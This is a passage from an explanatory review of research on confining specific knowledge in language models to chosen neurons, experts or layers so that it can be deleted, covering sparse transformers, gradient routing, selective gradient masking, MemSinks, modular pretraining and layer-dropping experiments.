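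To measure circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do it to a fixed standard when all other nodes were replaced with their average values. A node is a single neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to a dimension of the residual stream. They measured a circuit's size by counting the nonzero weights between its nodes. Averaged over the tasks, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model with the same prediction loss. Removing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

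Three of the circuits were simple enough to interpret by hand, at about a day's work each.

| Task | Main parts (layers counted from zero) | Connections of these parts, including those the task does not use |
|---|---|---|
| Close a string with the matching quotation mark | Two neurons in the layer 0 MLP, one head in layer 10 | 41 |
| Close a flat or a nested list | One head in layer 2, one in layer 4 | 283 |
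| Recall whether a variable is a set or a string | One head in layer 4, one in layer 6 | 100 |

In the first circuit, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records its type. The head later uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type. The task uses only 9 of the 41 connections, so these parts may also serve other purposes. Each of the three behaviours spans at least two layers. In the model that closes lists, layer 3 largely repeats the work of layer 2, so sparsity did not remove redundancy between layers.

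The list circuit estimates how deeply brackets are nested by averaging over all earlier tokens, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. The full model made this mistake, as predicted, and so did dense models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, because graphics processors are built to multiply full blocks of numbers. Making a model sparser at a fixed total size also worsens its predictions. Widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves its predictions and makes its circuits smaller, but the researchers had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. As a partial remedy,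 they trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with linear maps that translate between their internal states. Editing a sparse model's internal record of the type of quotation mark then changed the dense model's answer, but a similar edit for a second task had a weaker effect.

Complex tasks still involved concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights in one of these coding models and in a sparse model trained on simple stories. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in dense models. But the paper notes that the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so an interpretable weight can still entangle two behaviours.

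None of the 20 tasks requires the model to recall a fact about the world. Gao and colleagues gave their models a separate dense table of which token tends to follow which, so that the sparse weights did not have to memorise these pairs. Dates of birth would be a harder case than quotation marks, because no short rule produces them. Nichani and colleagues found that the number of facts a small transformer can store grows with its number of parameters. This suggests that a model with few nonzero weights would have to be very wide to store many birthdays.

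### Experts that nobody assigned

Many large language models already divide their work among separate parts, for reasons of efficiency. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP in some or all of its layers with a set of smaller MLPs, called experts. At each token, a router scores the experts and uses only the few with the highest scores. One might hope for an expert on biography and another on chemistry, but the router learns only what helps prediction. Training usually adds a second term that spreads tokens evenly, so that no expert stands idle. For N experts, a common form is:

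balance penalty = N · Σᵢ fᵢ · pᵢ

Here fᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert i, and pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. With eight equally used experts, the penalty is 1. Suppose one expert handles only dates of birth, which make up 1% of the tokens, and the other seven share the rest equally. If the probabilities match the shares, the penalty rises to 1.12, and the router can lower it by sending unrelated tokens to the date expert. Neither the balance penalty nor the prediction loss includes a term for subject matter.

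Experts specialise, but seldom in the categories a person would have chosen. According to the survey *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026), designers of multi-task systems typically encourage specialisation through the router and the loss, without strictly limiting which tasks an expert may serve. It also cites an analysis of the open model OLMoE, in which some experts concentrated on particular abilities or parts of the training data. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that experts are less polysemantic than ordinary MLPs. It describes them as specialists in narrow linguistic or semantic operations rather than in broad subjects or particular tokens. If so, recalling a date of birth could use one expert that handles names and another that handles years, both of which would also serve many other behaviours.

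Some designs aim for more interpretable experts by using many more of them. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) stores its experts in a compressed, factorised form, which makes large numbers practical. The researchers removed experts from image models one at a time and checked which classes lost accuracy. Removing a perfectly specialised expert would affect only one class, and experts came steadily closer to this as their number rose from 32 to 1,024. But this measure does not penalise a class for depending on several experts, so a model could score well even if every behaviour were spread across several experts. Golechha and colleagues describe Monet, a 2024 design that also trains experts to respond to distinct types of input without anyone assigning the types.

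Giving experts different roles does not guarantee that they learn separate representations either. *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) discusses models that combine several kinds of input, such as pictures and text. In some of these models, one expert handles information that the inputs share and others handle what is unique to each, yet the experts may still learn heavily overlapping representations. Assigning a topic's examples to one expert in advance is a more direct solution, but it requires labels. It would also leave the attention heads shared, since all experts in a layer usually receive the output of the same heads.

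### Small circuits can still overlap

Circuit size, the main measure of success for both the cluster penalty and the sparse transformers, is a poor measure of entanglement. Suppose recalling dates of birth takes 100 connections, recalling capital cities also takes 100, and the two share 80 of these connections. Both circuits are tiny, but deleting one would probably destroy the other behaviour. Two circuits of 1,000 connections with none in common would score worse on size but be much easier to separate. The direct test is to remove one task's circuit and measure performance on all the other tasks, as Li and Subramani did in ordinary models.

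An engineer who wanted to remove dates of birth from a sparse or clustered model would therefore still have to find them after training. Smaller circuits should make both the dates and any overlap easier to find. If the dates shared most of their connections with dates of death, however, the engineer could do little except retrain from different starting weights, with no reason to expect a better division. This is because the penalties reduce the number or length of connections, and sharing a part between two similar behaviours is often the most effective way to do that.

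## Can training confine a chosen behaviour to chosen heads and neurons?

Sparse and modular training doesn't let an engineer choose which heads and neurons carry a behaviour. If the engineer can label examples of the behaviour in the training data, training can instead direct what the model learns from them into reserved heads and neurons. Deleting those heads and neurons should then remove the behaviour and little else. This has worked fairly well in experiments on broad subjects such as biology and virology, in models of up to 5 billion parameters. There is much less evidence that it works for anything as narrow as dates of birth.

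These methods split the training data into forget data, which are labelled examples of the behaviour to be confined, and retain data, which are examples of everything else the model should be able to do.

### Routing gradients by label

Training calculates its gradients by working backwards from the error in a prediction. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed changing only the backward step. At chosen points in the network, they multiply the gradient by a mask that depends on the example's label:

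output = m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

Here a is a neuron's activity, and stop(a) has the same value but passes no gradient back. The output equals a for any m, so m doesn't change the prediction. When m = 1, the example updates the weights that feed the neuron as usual, but when m = 0, no gradient reaches them through that neuron. To confine dates of birth to 64 neurons of an MLP, an engineer would set m to 0 for the MLP's other neurons whenever the model trains on a date of birth.

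Cloud and colleagues call the full procedure Expand, Route, Ablate. They tested it on a transformer with 28 million parameters, using children's stories as data. The forget data were all the stories that mentioned a forest, a tree or a woodland, about a fifth of the total. They added new neurons to some layers and trained the model from scratch. On selected tokens in the forget stories, they lowered the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that the new neurons did most of the learning. They then deleted the new neurons and briefly retrained the model on retain data to repair the damage. The need for repair suggests that the rest of the model had relied on the new neurons.

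Cloud and colleagues checked for such a separation in a simpler experiment. They trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other, with a penalty that kept the code sparse. They then trained a new decoder on the second half alone. It reconstructed 5 to 9 well, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same image every time. The test was demanding because a code learned from only five of the digits is normally good enough to reconstruct the other five.

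### Absorption

With perfect labels, a simpler way to keep a behaviour out of a model is data filtering, which removes the forget data before training. Its main weakness is that labels are rarely perfect. One classifier for hazardous biology catches 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous, so filtering with it removes more than 8% of the training data. A looser filter would let through more hazardous text, and the model would learn from it.

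Gradient routing can tolerate missing labels because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once labelled examples have trained the reserved part of the model to handle a behaviour, that part is also active on unlabelled examples of the same behaviour. Training on those examples then mostly updates the reserved part, even though no mask restricts the updates to it.

Cloud and colleagues routed the learning from every token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18 of a 303-million-parameter model. After training, the output vectors closest to that dimension included those for "California", as intended, but also "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. Absorption therefore extends to whatever the model treats as similar. This helps when the labels miss some examples of the behaviour, but it can also draw in related behaviours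 that the engineer wants to keep.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version, called selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. It reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer and sorts the training data into three groups. One of these, the unlabelled group, contains everything the classifier is unsure about and may include missed examples of the behaviour.

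| Data | Reserved part while the model predicts | Updates the reserved part? | Updates the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget | Active | Yes | No |
| Unlabelled | Active | Yes | Yes |
| Retain | Set to zero | No | Yes |

On forget data, the method calculates all the gradients as usual, then discards those for parameters outside the reserved part. The original version of gradient routing instead stops the gradient at the neurons' activations, which has two drawbacks. It changes the gradients that reach earlier layers, including their reserved neurons, and it still lets forget data change the matrix that writes the neurons' output to the residual stream, because the gradient reaches that matrix before it is blocked.

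On retain data, the method sets the reserved part to zero before the model predicts. This trains the rest of the model to work without it, as it must after the reserved part is deleted.

Shilov and colleagues first tried to confine Spanish to one of 32 heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer, which is just under 2% of the parameters by the dimensions they give. They trained the model, which had 64 million parameters, on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish. They labelled a quarter of the English stories as retain data and left the rest unlabelled.

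With 1% of the Spanish left unlabelled, the model trained with selective gradient masking predicted English about as well as a filtered model did after 80% of its training. At any given level of English performance, though, it was worse at Spanish than the filtered model. As more Spanish went unlabelled, filtering got worse faster than selective gradient masking did.

The second model had 254 million parameters and trained on English Wikipedia. The subject to remove was biology, whose articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with a weak filter, which removed those articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They converted each loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 5% means ordinary training would have reached the same loss with 5% less computation.

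| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on related subjects | Penalty on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |

The penalty on general knowledge appears as 6% elsewhere in the paper. It is negative for the filters because the computation saved by leaving out biology was used to train on other articles. Selective gradient masking removed slightly more knowledge of biology than either filter, and it harmed knowledge of related subjects less than the strict filter did. Another experiment, with articles on the military and warfare, gave similar results.

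The result for biology looks different given that the model's penalty on biology was already 85% before the reserved heads and neurons were deleted. Those heads and neurons had learned little biology, and the rules had kept it out of the rest of the model, so the method had mostly prevented the model from learning biology.

A looser version confined more of the biology knowledge to the reserved part of the model. It reserved 256 neurons per layer and let biology articles update the embeddings and the MLPs' output matrices. The penalty on biology was 30% before the reserved part was deleted and 88% after. The model could use much more biology before the deletion than the stricter version could, but it also retained more afterwards.

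### Leakage and relearning

After a deletion or erasure, a high loss may only reflect damage to the model's output. Shilov and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting token scores after deletion to correct for words that had become artificially improbable. They also used two tests of confinement.

The first test, leakage, measures how much the rest of the model learns from unlabelled forget data. For a model trained with the masks, the researchers look up how much Spanish an ordinary model would need in its training data to predict Spanish equally well:

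leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens the masked model saw)

In one run, a fifth of the Spanish data, about 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 0.007. Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

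In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but the range of sizes is small. The researchers also did not adjust token scores in this test, so some of the apparent absence of Spanish could be due to disruption.

To see whether absorption explained the low leakage, the researchers switched off all the masks in a trained model and measured how strongly Spanish and English text would change each part of it. Spanish would mostly change the reserved part, as absorption predicts. But both languages would change the rest of the model by similar amounts, with English changing it slightly more. The direction of those changes may matter more than their size, and the researchers did not measure it.

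The second test is relearning, suggested earlier as a way to detect hidden knowledge. The researchers retrained the model on biology and measured how much text it needed to match an ordinary model. They compared this with the amount needed by filtered models, which never saw the labelled articles.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| RMU, a standard unlearning method | 13 million |
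| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning, retrains a finished model to scramble its internal representations of the forget data. The model recovered about seven times faster after RMU than after selective gradient masking.

Shilov and colleagues also checked whether the masked model was slow to relearn just because it was a slightly worse model overall. They repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge was about level with the masked model's. The masked model still took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered one, but it improved faster at the start, which suggests that the deletion had removed some of the biology knowledge only superficially.

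### When the rest comes to depend on the reserved part

Ghosal and colleagues had judged gradient masking much less favourably earlier in 2025. They used the same children's stories as in their pruning experiment and tried to confine the memorised text of the repeated stories to reserved neurons. In each MLP, the repeated stories could update only these neurons, and the other stories could update only the rest.

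This model was worse at predicting new stories than one trained normally, even before the researchers removed anything. They attribute this to the general neurons learning nothing from the repeated stories. Those made up about 39% of the stories the model saw in training, so the general neurons lost much useful training text. Removing the reserved neurons made the predictions worse still, and this damage grew as training went on.

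Ghosal and colleagues call the cause of this second problem co-adaptation. Suppose a score should be 1.0 on ordinary text. A reserved neuron has learned from a repeated story to add 0.3 to the score, and it also does this on ordinary text because the story and ordinary text share features. When the general neurons train on ordinary text, they learn to add only the remaining 0.7. Deleting the reserved neuron then leaves the score at 0.7, even though training on ordinary text never changed that neuron.

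The researchers prove a version of this for a simplified linear network. After the reserved neurons are deleted, the network's output differs from that of a network that never saw the memorised text, and the minimum difference the proof guarantees grows with further training, at least at first. The proof assumes that the reserved neurons stay active while the network trains on other text. Masking gradients controls which parameters each text can change, but the general neurons still adjust to what the reserved neurons add to the output.

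### Memorisation sinks

Their alternative, MemSinks, lets every text update the shared neurons and assigns each text a set of extra neurons. In their smaller experiments, 70% of the neurons in each MLP were always active, and the other 30% formed a pool of sink neurons. Each text's identification number determined which 30% of the pool was active whenever the model trained on that text. Texts could share sink neurons, since there were far fewer neurons than texts. After training, the researchers removed the whole pool.

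The method relies on forgetting to clear memorised text from the shared neurons, because no rule keeps it out. Training constantly reinforces what the repeated story has in common with other stories. It reinforces the story's exact wording only when the story recurs, and training on other texts erodes that wording in the shared neurons in between. The story's sink neurons keep the wording because they are inactive for most of those other texts. Since they already supply it, training does less to rebuild it in the shared neurons. The active sinks also change from text to text, which makes it hard for the shared neurons to depend on any of them.

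On the children's stories, the model without its sinks predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model, and better than one that had seen no repeated stories. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from nearly zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. The method therefore removed much of the memorised text, but some remained in the shared neurons.

Ghosal and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 1 and 2 billion tokens of mostly web text with some repeated stories. An ordinary model's loss was far lower on the repeated stories than on new ones, and removing the sinks closed at least half of this gap. The models also kept the benefit of repetition, since they predicted new stories at least as well as models that had seen each story once. The researchers did not test how quickly retraining would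 restore the memorised text, or whether an attacker could extract it.

### Does masking on retain data explain the disagreement?

Selective gradient masking sets the reserved part to zero on retain data, unlike the gradient masking that Ghosal and colleagues tested. This difference could explain why deletion did so much more damage in their experiment. In the invented example, if a reserved neuron outputs zero on ordinary text, the general neurons learn to supply the full 1.0. This also closes the gap in the proof.

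But Shilov and colleagues silenced the reserved part on only a quarter of the English stories and a tenth of the Wikipedia articles outside biology. It stayed active on the unlabelled rest, so co-adaptation could still have occurred. General knowledge suffered only slightly, which suggests that regularly training without the reserved part is enough to prevent most co-adaptation.

None of these experiments changed this step alone. Shilov and colleagues tested the original version of gradient routing on Wikipedia, and it performed badly there too. Its final losses were roughly those of the weakly filtered model a fifth of the way through training. But the two versions differ in both where they block the gradient and how many layers they cover, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

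Silencing the reserved part also can't explain the poor predictions before any deletion, which probably depend on what the masks withhold from the rest of the model. Ghosal and colleagues withheld more than a third of the training text and later tested on the same kind of text. Shilov and colleagues withheld a small share, on a subject they wanted to remove from the model. Their method also harmed the model's performance in medicine and chemistry, which biology articles would have helped it learn.

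Shilov and colleagues tested a variant that they say closely resembles MemSinks, in which biology articles could also update the attention heads and the MLPs' output matrices. The model was better at general knowledge, but its overall trade-off was worse than with full masking or either filter. This is weak evidence against MemSinks itself, because the variant had one reserved set for a whole subject. MemSinks relies on the shared neurons forgetting the wording of a particular text, whereas every new biology article would train them on the subject again.

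### Separate modules for separate subjects

An older design, DEMix (2021), splits the training data by domain and gives each domain its own expert in every layer. Switching off a domain's experts leaves roughly the model that would have resulted from never training on that domain. Unlike the experts described in the previous section, these specialise in subjects that a person chose.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) combined this with gradient routing and tested it on much larger models. The method, GRAM, keeps a large, always-active core MLP in every layer and adds a small module for each subject. A developer could then give virologists a version with the virology module and everyone else a version without it.

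Two settings deal with the problems that Ghosal and colleagues identified. On text about a subject, its module always learns, and the core also learns from a random half of the batches. The core therefore misses less useful text. On general text, the core works alone in 80% of the batches, and in the rest a randomly chosen module is active too. The core gets used to working with or without the modules. Roland and colleagues found that activating modules too often on general text can make the model worse, which is some support for keeping reserved parts mostly silent there. (These are the settings for their 800-million-parameter model.)

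They first tested GRAM on children's stories, with modules for four of the 48 topics. The table gives compute ratios, where 0.95 means that the model did as well as an ordinary model that had completed 95% of its training.

| Method | Other topics | Topic kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
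| LoRA adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt, an unlearning method | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The filtered models reach 0.78 even on topics they never saw, because most of what makes a story predictable doesn't depend on its topic. GRAM comes close to the filtered models in every column, with one training run instead of five. DEMix does badly because it has no shared core, so each expert has to learn basic language from its own small share of the stories.

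A model with 800 million parameters had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text. GRAM again matched filtering. When the researchers removed half of the labels, GRAM did much better, with a ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects compared with 0.85 for filtering. They attribute this to absorption but say they haven't tested the explanation directly.

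They also trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In larger models, deleting modules removed more knowledge of the targeted subjects, while general performance held up. Filtering showed the same pattern. The trend is less certain for the largest models, because the researchers trained only one model per method at 2 billion parameters and above, and the 5-billion-parameter GRAM model had an unexpectedly high score on virology, the subject it was meant to keep.

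A simpler method did almost as well when all the labels were available. It trains a model on general text only, freezes it, then trains a small LoRA adapter for each subject. To the extent that the labels are right, nothing about a subject can enter the frozen model, which guarantees confinement. GRAM was better when half of the labels were missing and when several subjects had to be available at once. With complete labels and one subject to confine, there may be little reason to use gradient routing.

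### Moving knowledge in a finished model

All of these methods require training from the start. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move knowledge that a trained model already has. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, and they applied it to three open ones, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters.

REX adds eight new experts to every layer by copying the experts that the router chooses more often for hazardous text than for ordinary text, and it weakens the originals. The model then trains on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, ordinary text updates only the old ones, and both update the router. The new experts are unavailable on ordinary text, so the model has to process it with the old ones alone. Additional penalties train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts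 and keep ordinary text away from them. After training, REX deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

The models were scored on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25% accuracy. Every model was then fine-tuned on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with life-science material removed.

| Model | Original score (%) | REX, before and after fine-tuning (%) | RMU alone, before and after fine-tuning (%) |
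|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 32.4 → 42.8 | 44.1 → 78.3 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 29.6 → 55.0 | 37.4 → 82.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 33.6 → 41.3 | 29.2 → 60.8 |

The comparison favours REX because Jin and colleagues restored the hazardous experts before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards, so those experts could absorb any hazardous knowledge the fine-tuning revived. This procedure suits a developer who fine-tunes a model before releasing it. Someone who downloads and fine-tunes the released model doesn't have those experts, and the experiment doesn't show how quickly the hazardous knowledge would return in that case.

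The relocation was also incomplete. In Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of old experts at random left it at 78.9%. The new experts therefore did hold hazardous knowledge, but most of it was still available elsewhere in the model, and RMU had to suppress the rest. Returning the new experts to the cleaned model raised the score from 29.6% to 61.9%, so they were enough to restore much of the behaviour.

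### Could anyone label dates of birth?

The labels in these experiments were mostly coarse. Shilov and colleagues gave each article one topic from Wikipedia's own classifier, and Roland and colleagues labelled each document by its source. MemSinks needs no subject labels, but every copy of a text must have the same identification number. The method still worked when about 10% of these numbers were wrong, but it isolated memorised text much less well when half were wrong.

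For dates of birth, the labels have to apply to individual tokens rather than whole documents. A biography of Einstein mentions his birth date once or twice among thousands of other words, so labelling the whole biography as forget data would also confine what the model learns about his physics.

| Text | Sensible label | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| "Einstein was born on 14 March **1879**" | Forget, for the date only | Easy to find by pattern or from a database |
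| "Albert Einstein (**1879**–1955)" | Forget, for the first year only | The second year should stay |
| "In 1905, at the age of **26**, Einstein published four papers" | Unlabelled | Reveals the year only by subtraction |
| "Thomas Edison demonstrated his light bulb in **1879**" | Retain | Same token, different behaviour |

The "California" experiment shows that labels for single tokens are technically possible. Birth dates need more care because much of the recall seems to happen earlier in the text, at the person's name. A mask applied only where the model predicts "1879" would leave the MLPs unprotected at Einstein's name, so the error would travel back through attention and change ordinary neurons there. Discarding parameter gradients, as selective gradient masking does, avoids this if the date's error is kept separate from the rest. An engineer could do this by running each biography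 twice, once scoring only the birth date as forget data and once scoring only the other words as retain data.

Missing labels may matter more for birth dates than they did for Spanish or virology, which have their own vocabularies. Birth dates use the same months and digits as every other date, and the names next to them appear in all kinds of text. Absorption might therefore draw in dates of death, or other facts about the same people. Roland and colleagues warn that some behaviours may overlap too much for any method to separate them.

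A model may also use different parts for the same fact in different tasks. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found small sets of heads and neurons that a model needs for one fact in one task but that hardly affect the same fact in other tasks. Labels that cover only sentences with "was born on" might therefore leave intact the parts that a model uses to compare two people's ages.

The amount of data is less of an obstacle. Each subject made up only about 0.25% of the training text for the 800-million-parameter GRAM model, though the researchers showed it to the model three or four times as often as its share would imply. The reserved part would also need enough capacity to store everyone's birth date.

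Researchers have begun to work on narrower targets. According to Roland and colleagues, *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) uses sparse masks to confine many individual facts at a single model size. Confining one kind of fact for everyone, such as birth dates, is a different task. Invented biographies like those of Allen-Zhu and Li would suit it well because every birth date in them is known. Researchers could hide a chosen share of the labels, delete the reserved part of the model, and measure how well it still recalls the same people's birth cities and employers.

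## Can whole layers be trained to hold separate behaviours?

Gradient routing and related methods usually confine a behaviour to reserved heads and neurons in many layers at once. Confining it to a single layer is harder, because a transformer recalls a fact in steps at different depths, and one layer can hold one step much more easily than all of them. To give Einstein's year of birth, for example, a model first joins the parts of his name, then looks up facts about him, and then carries the year to the end of the prompt.

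Removing one step may be enough to erase dates of birth, because recall fails if any step is missing. But deleting a layer is harmless only if no other behaviour depends on it. Many other behaviours also use the steps that join names and carry years, so only the lookup step could plausibly have a layer reserved for dates of birth.

Layers also have more opportunity to co-adapt than heads in the same layer do. Those heads don't read each other's outputs, but every later layer reads what a reserved layer writes and may come to depend on it for other behaviours.

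Several proposals could make layers more separate, but most of the research behind them had other aims, such as faster or cheaper models.

### Exchanging layers between models

One informal proposal is to train several language models in parallel, from different random starting weights, and occasionally swap the nth layer of one with the nth layer of another. A layer could then no longer rely on the quirks of its neighbours, because they might change at any time. This is meant to make the models develop a stable, shared convention for what passes from one layer to the next, which would also make the layers easier to interpret.

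Nobody appears to have tested this on language models. In the closest early test, *Towards Reusable Network Components by Learning Compatible Representations*, Gygli, Uijlings and Ferrari (2020) trained two image networks on different image collections that shared nine classes. They then joined the lower part of each network to the upper part of the other and measured accuracy without retraining.

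| How the two networks trained | Accuracy after recombination (%) |
|---|---|
| Independently | 10.6 |
| From the same starting weights | 25.1 |
| With a shared extra task, predicting how far an image was rotated | 50.1 |
| With a shared extra task, telling the common classes apart | 65.8 |
| With all three measures | 76.7 |
| Upper bound, no recombination | 85.6 |

Independent networks did no better than chance. A shared extra task helped because both lower parts had to feed the same output, which pushed them towards one convention. The networks still did their own tasks as well as before. Compatibility was harder to add late, and the rotation task gave only 19.7% when the two networks started from different pretrained weights. This somewhat supports exchanging layers from the start of training.

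*Neural Interoperability Protocols* (Bagheri, 2026) specified an interface in advance and then trained separate models to use it. In one experiment, eight tiny models learned to look up a value by its key, passing the information through a vector of four numbers. All eight scored 100%. When one model received another's vector, accuracy was 100% if training had also fixed what the vector should mean, and 35.65% if it had not.

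Bagheri also found that a boundary after the second layer worked in a two-layer model but much less well in a four-layer model, where moving it to the end of the last layer restored good performance. The right boundary therefore depends on which step the model has completed, and the layer's number is a poor guide to that. In another experiment, the interface specified three of four pieces of information. Those three transferred between models with 95.3% accuracy and the fourth with 25.6%, about the level of chance, although each model retained all four for its own computation. These results come from one preprint on small models, but they suggest that an interface standardises only the information that training explicitly specifies.

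A stable interface also doesn't give each behaviour its own layer. Suppose model A stores Einstein's date of birth in layer 5 and model B stores it in layer 6. If they swap layer 5, A has no copy and B has two. Training could prevent such losses through separation, where both models store the fact in the same layer, or through redundancy, where both keep copies in both layers. Separation uses less space, but redundancy doesn't require the models to use the same layer for the fact. Without an experiment, it is hard to say which would result.

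Researchers have also exchanged layers after training. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) combines layers from two fine-tuned versions of one model, one trained for safety and the other for several languages. Both versions start from the same weights, so their layers already encode information in mostly the same way. *No Free Swap* (2026) compares several tests on the layers of a single trained model, including replacing one layer with another, swapping two layers and deleting one. Layers that look alike in one test can look incompatible in another, so a layer that can be exchanged safely may still be unsafe to delete.

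### Dropping random layers

A simpler way to stop layers from depending on each other is to remove some of them at random during training. Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019) did this in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* with a method called LayerDrop, which gave each layer a 20% chance of being skipped at every training step. A 16-layer language model trained this way predicted Wikipedia text slightly better than one trained normally (a perplexity of 18.3 instead of 18.7; lower is better).

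The main benefit of LayerDrop was that Fan and colleagues could remove many layers from a trained model without retraining it. The smaller models performed better than models of the same depth trained from scratch. Simply removing every other layer worked surprisingly well. Models trained without LayerDrop performed poorly after the same pruning.

This might look like evidence of separate layers, since each can go without ruining the rest. But if a layer held a behaviour alone, removing it should remove that behaviour. LayerDrop rewards the opposite. Suppose a fact has copies in k layers, any one copy is enough, and training skips each layer with probability p. The chance that every copy is missing at a given step is:

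chance that the fact is unavailable = pᵏ

With p = 0.2, this is 20% for one copy, 4% for two and 0.8% for three. Each extra copy lowers the average loss, so training will favour copies as long as the model has room for them. Fan and colleagues say they drop groups of weights "to induce group redundancy". *Swapout* (2016) describes the same effect in image networks, where skipping a layer encourages the other layers to learn to replace it.

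None of these experiments counted the copies of individual facts, so the argument about dates of birth is an inference. The models' overall performance is consistent with that argument, but a model can lose rare facts without much change in its average score.

LayerDrop does train the rest of the model to work when a layer is missing, which separation also requires. To confine dates of birth to one layer, training would have to skip that layer on all other data, much as selective gradient masking switches off its reserved part on retain data.

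### One step of a computation per layer

Since layers perform steps of a computation, another approach is to try to assign one step to each layer. In an informal experiment, a researcher trained small transformers to combine the six ways of rotating or reflecting a triangle onto itself. Given a sequence of up to six of these moves, the model had to name the single move with the same overall effect. The order matters, since rotating then reflecting the triangle can give a different result from reflecting then rotating it.

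A model can solve this one move at a time, using the same table of 6 × 6 = 36 results at each step to combine the result so far with the next move. It can also memorise the answer to each of the 6⁶ = 46,656 six-move sequences. The researcher wanted the first solution, but ordinary training kept producing the second.

An earlier version of the task failed for a different reason. It used chains of plus and minus signs, such as "b = −a". The order of the steps doesn't matter in these chains, so the model could count the minus signs, which takes only one layer.

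Even on the triangle task, standard transformers always memorised the sequences when training scored their predictions for every token. They did better when training gave more weight to longer sequences and scored only the final answer until the model reached 100% accuracy, then every token. Success still depended on the random starting weights.

In a successful eight-layer model, the intermediate results became readable in roughly the right order, at layers 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 and 5. The second could be read with only 26% accuracy, compared with 17% by chance, and the researcher suspected that the fifth step used a combined lookup. Erasing an intermediate result before later layers had used it usually ruined the answer, while erasing it afterwards made no difference. A model that had memorised the sequences had no readable intermediate results, and the same erasures did not harm it.

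Training can encourage a model to work in stages, but the stages did not line up neatly with the layers. The result is also of limited use for separating behaviours, because each stage depends on the one before it, so deleting any of them should ruin the whole calculation. Transformers that use the same weights in every layer learned to work step by step more easily than standard ones, but no layer in those models can store anything the others don't.

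### Training only chosen layers

The most direct way to put new knowledge into a layer is to freeze the rest of the model and train that layer alone, so that everything the model learns is in that layer's weights. ROME's edits suggest that one layer can be enough for a single fact, but the method did badly with thousands of edits, so one layer may not be able to hold a large set of facts, such as everyone's date of birth.

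Freezing the other layers also leaves the model's existing knowledge where it was. If the model already gives Einstein's date of birth, training layer 6 on the same date may add a copy without removing what was already stored elsewhere. If the engineer later unfreezes the other layers and trains on text that includes the date, they can learn it too.

Gradient routing could maintain the restriction while the rest of the model keeps learning. The sample code from Cloud and colleagues applies a mask to the output of each layer in turn, so the method can work on whole layers as well as heads and neurons. In a transformer, however, a mask over the whole residual stream also blocks the gradient to every earlier layer, including one that the engineer wanted to train. The mask should therefore cover only what each unwanted layer adds to the stream, or training should discard those layers' parameter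 gradients, as selective gradient masking does. Cloud and colleagues did not use their method to train a behaviour into one whole layer.

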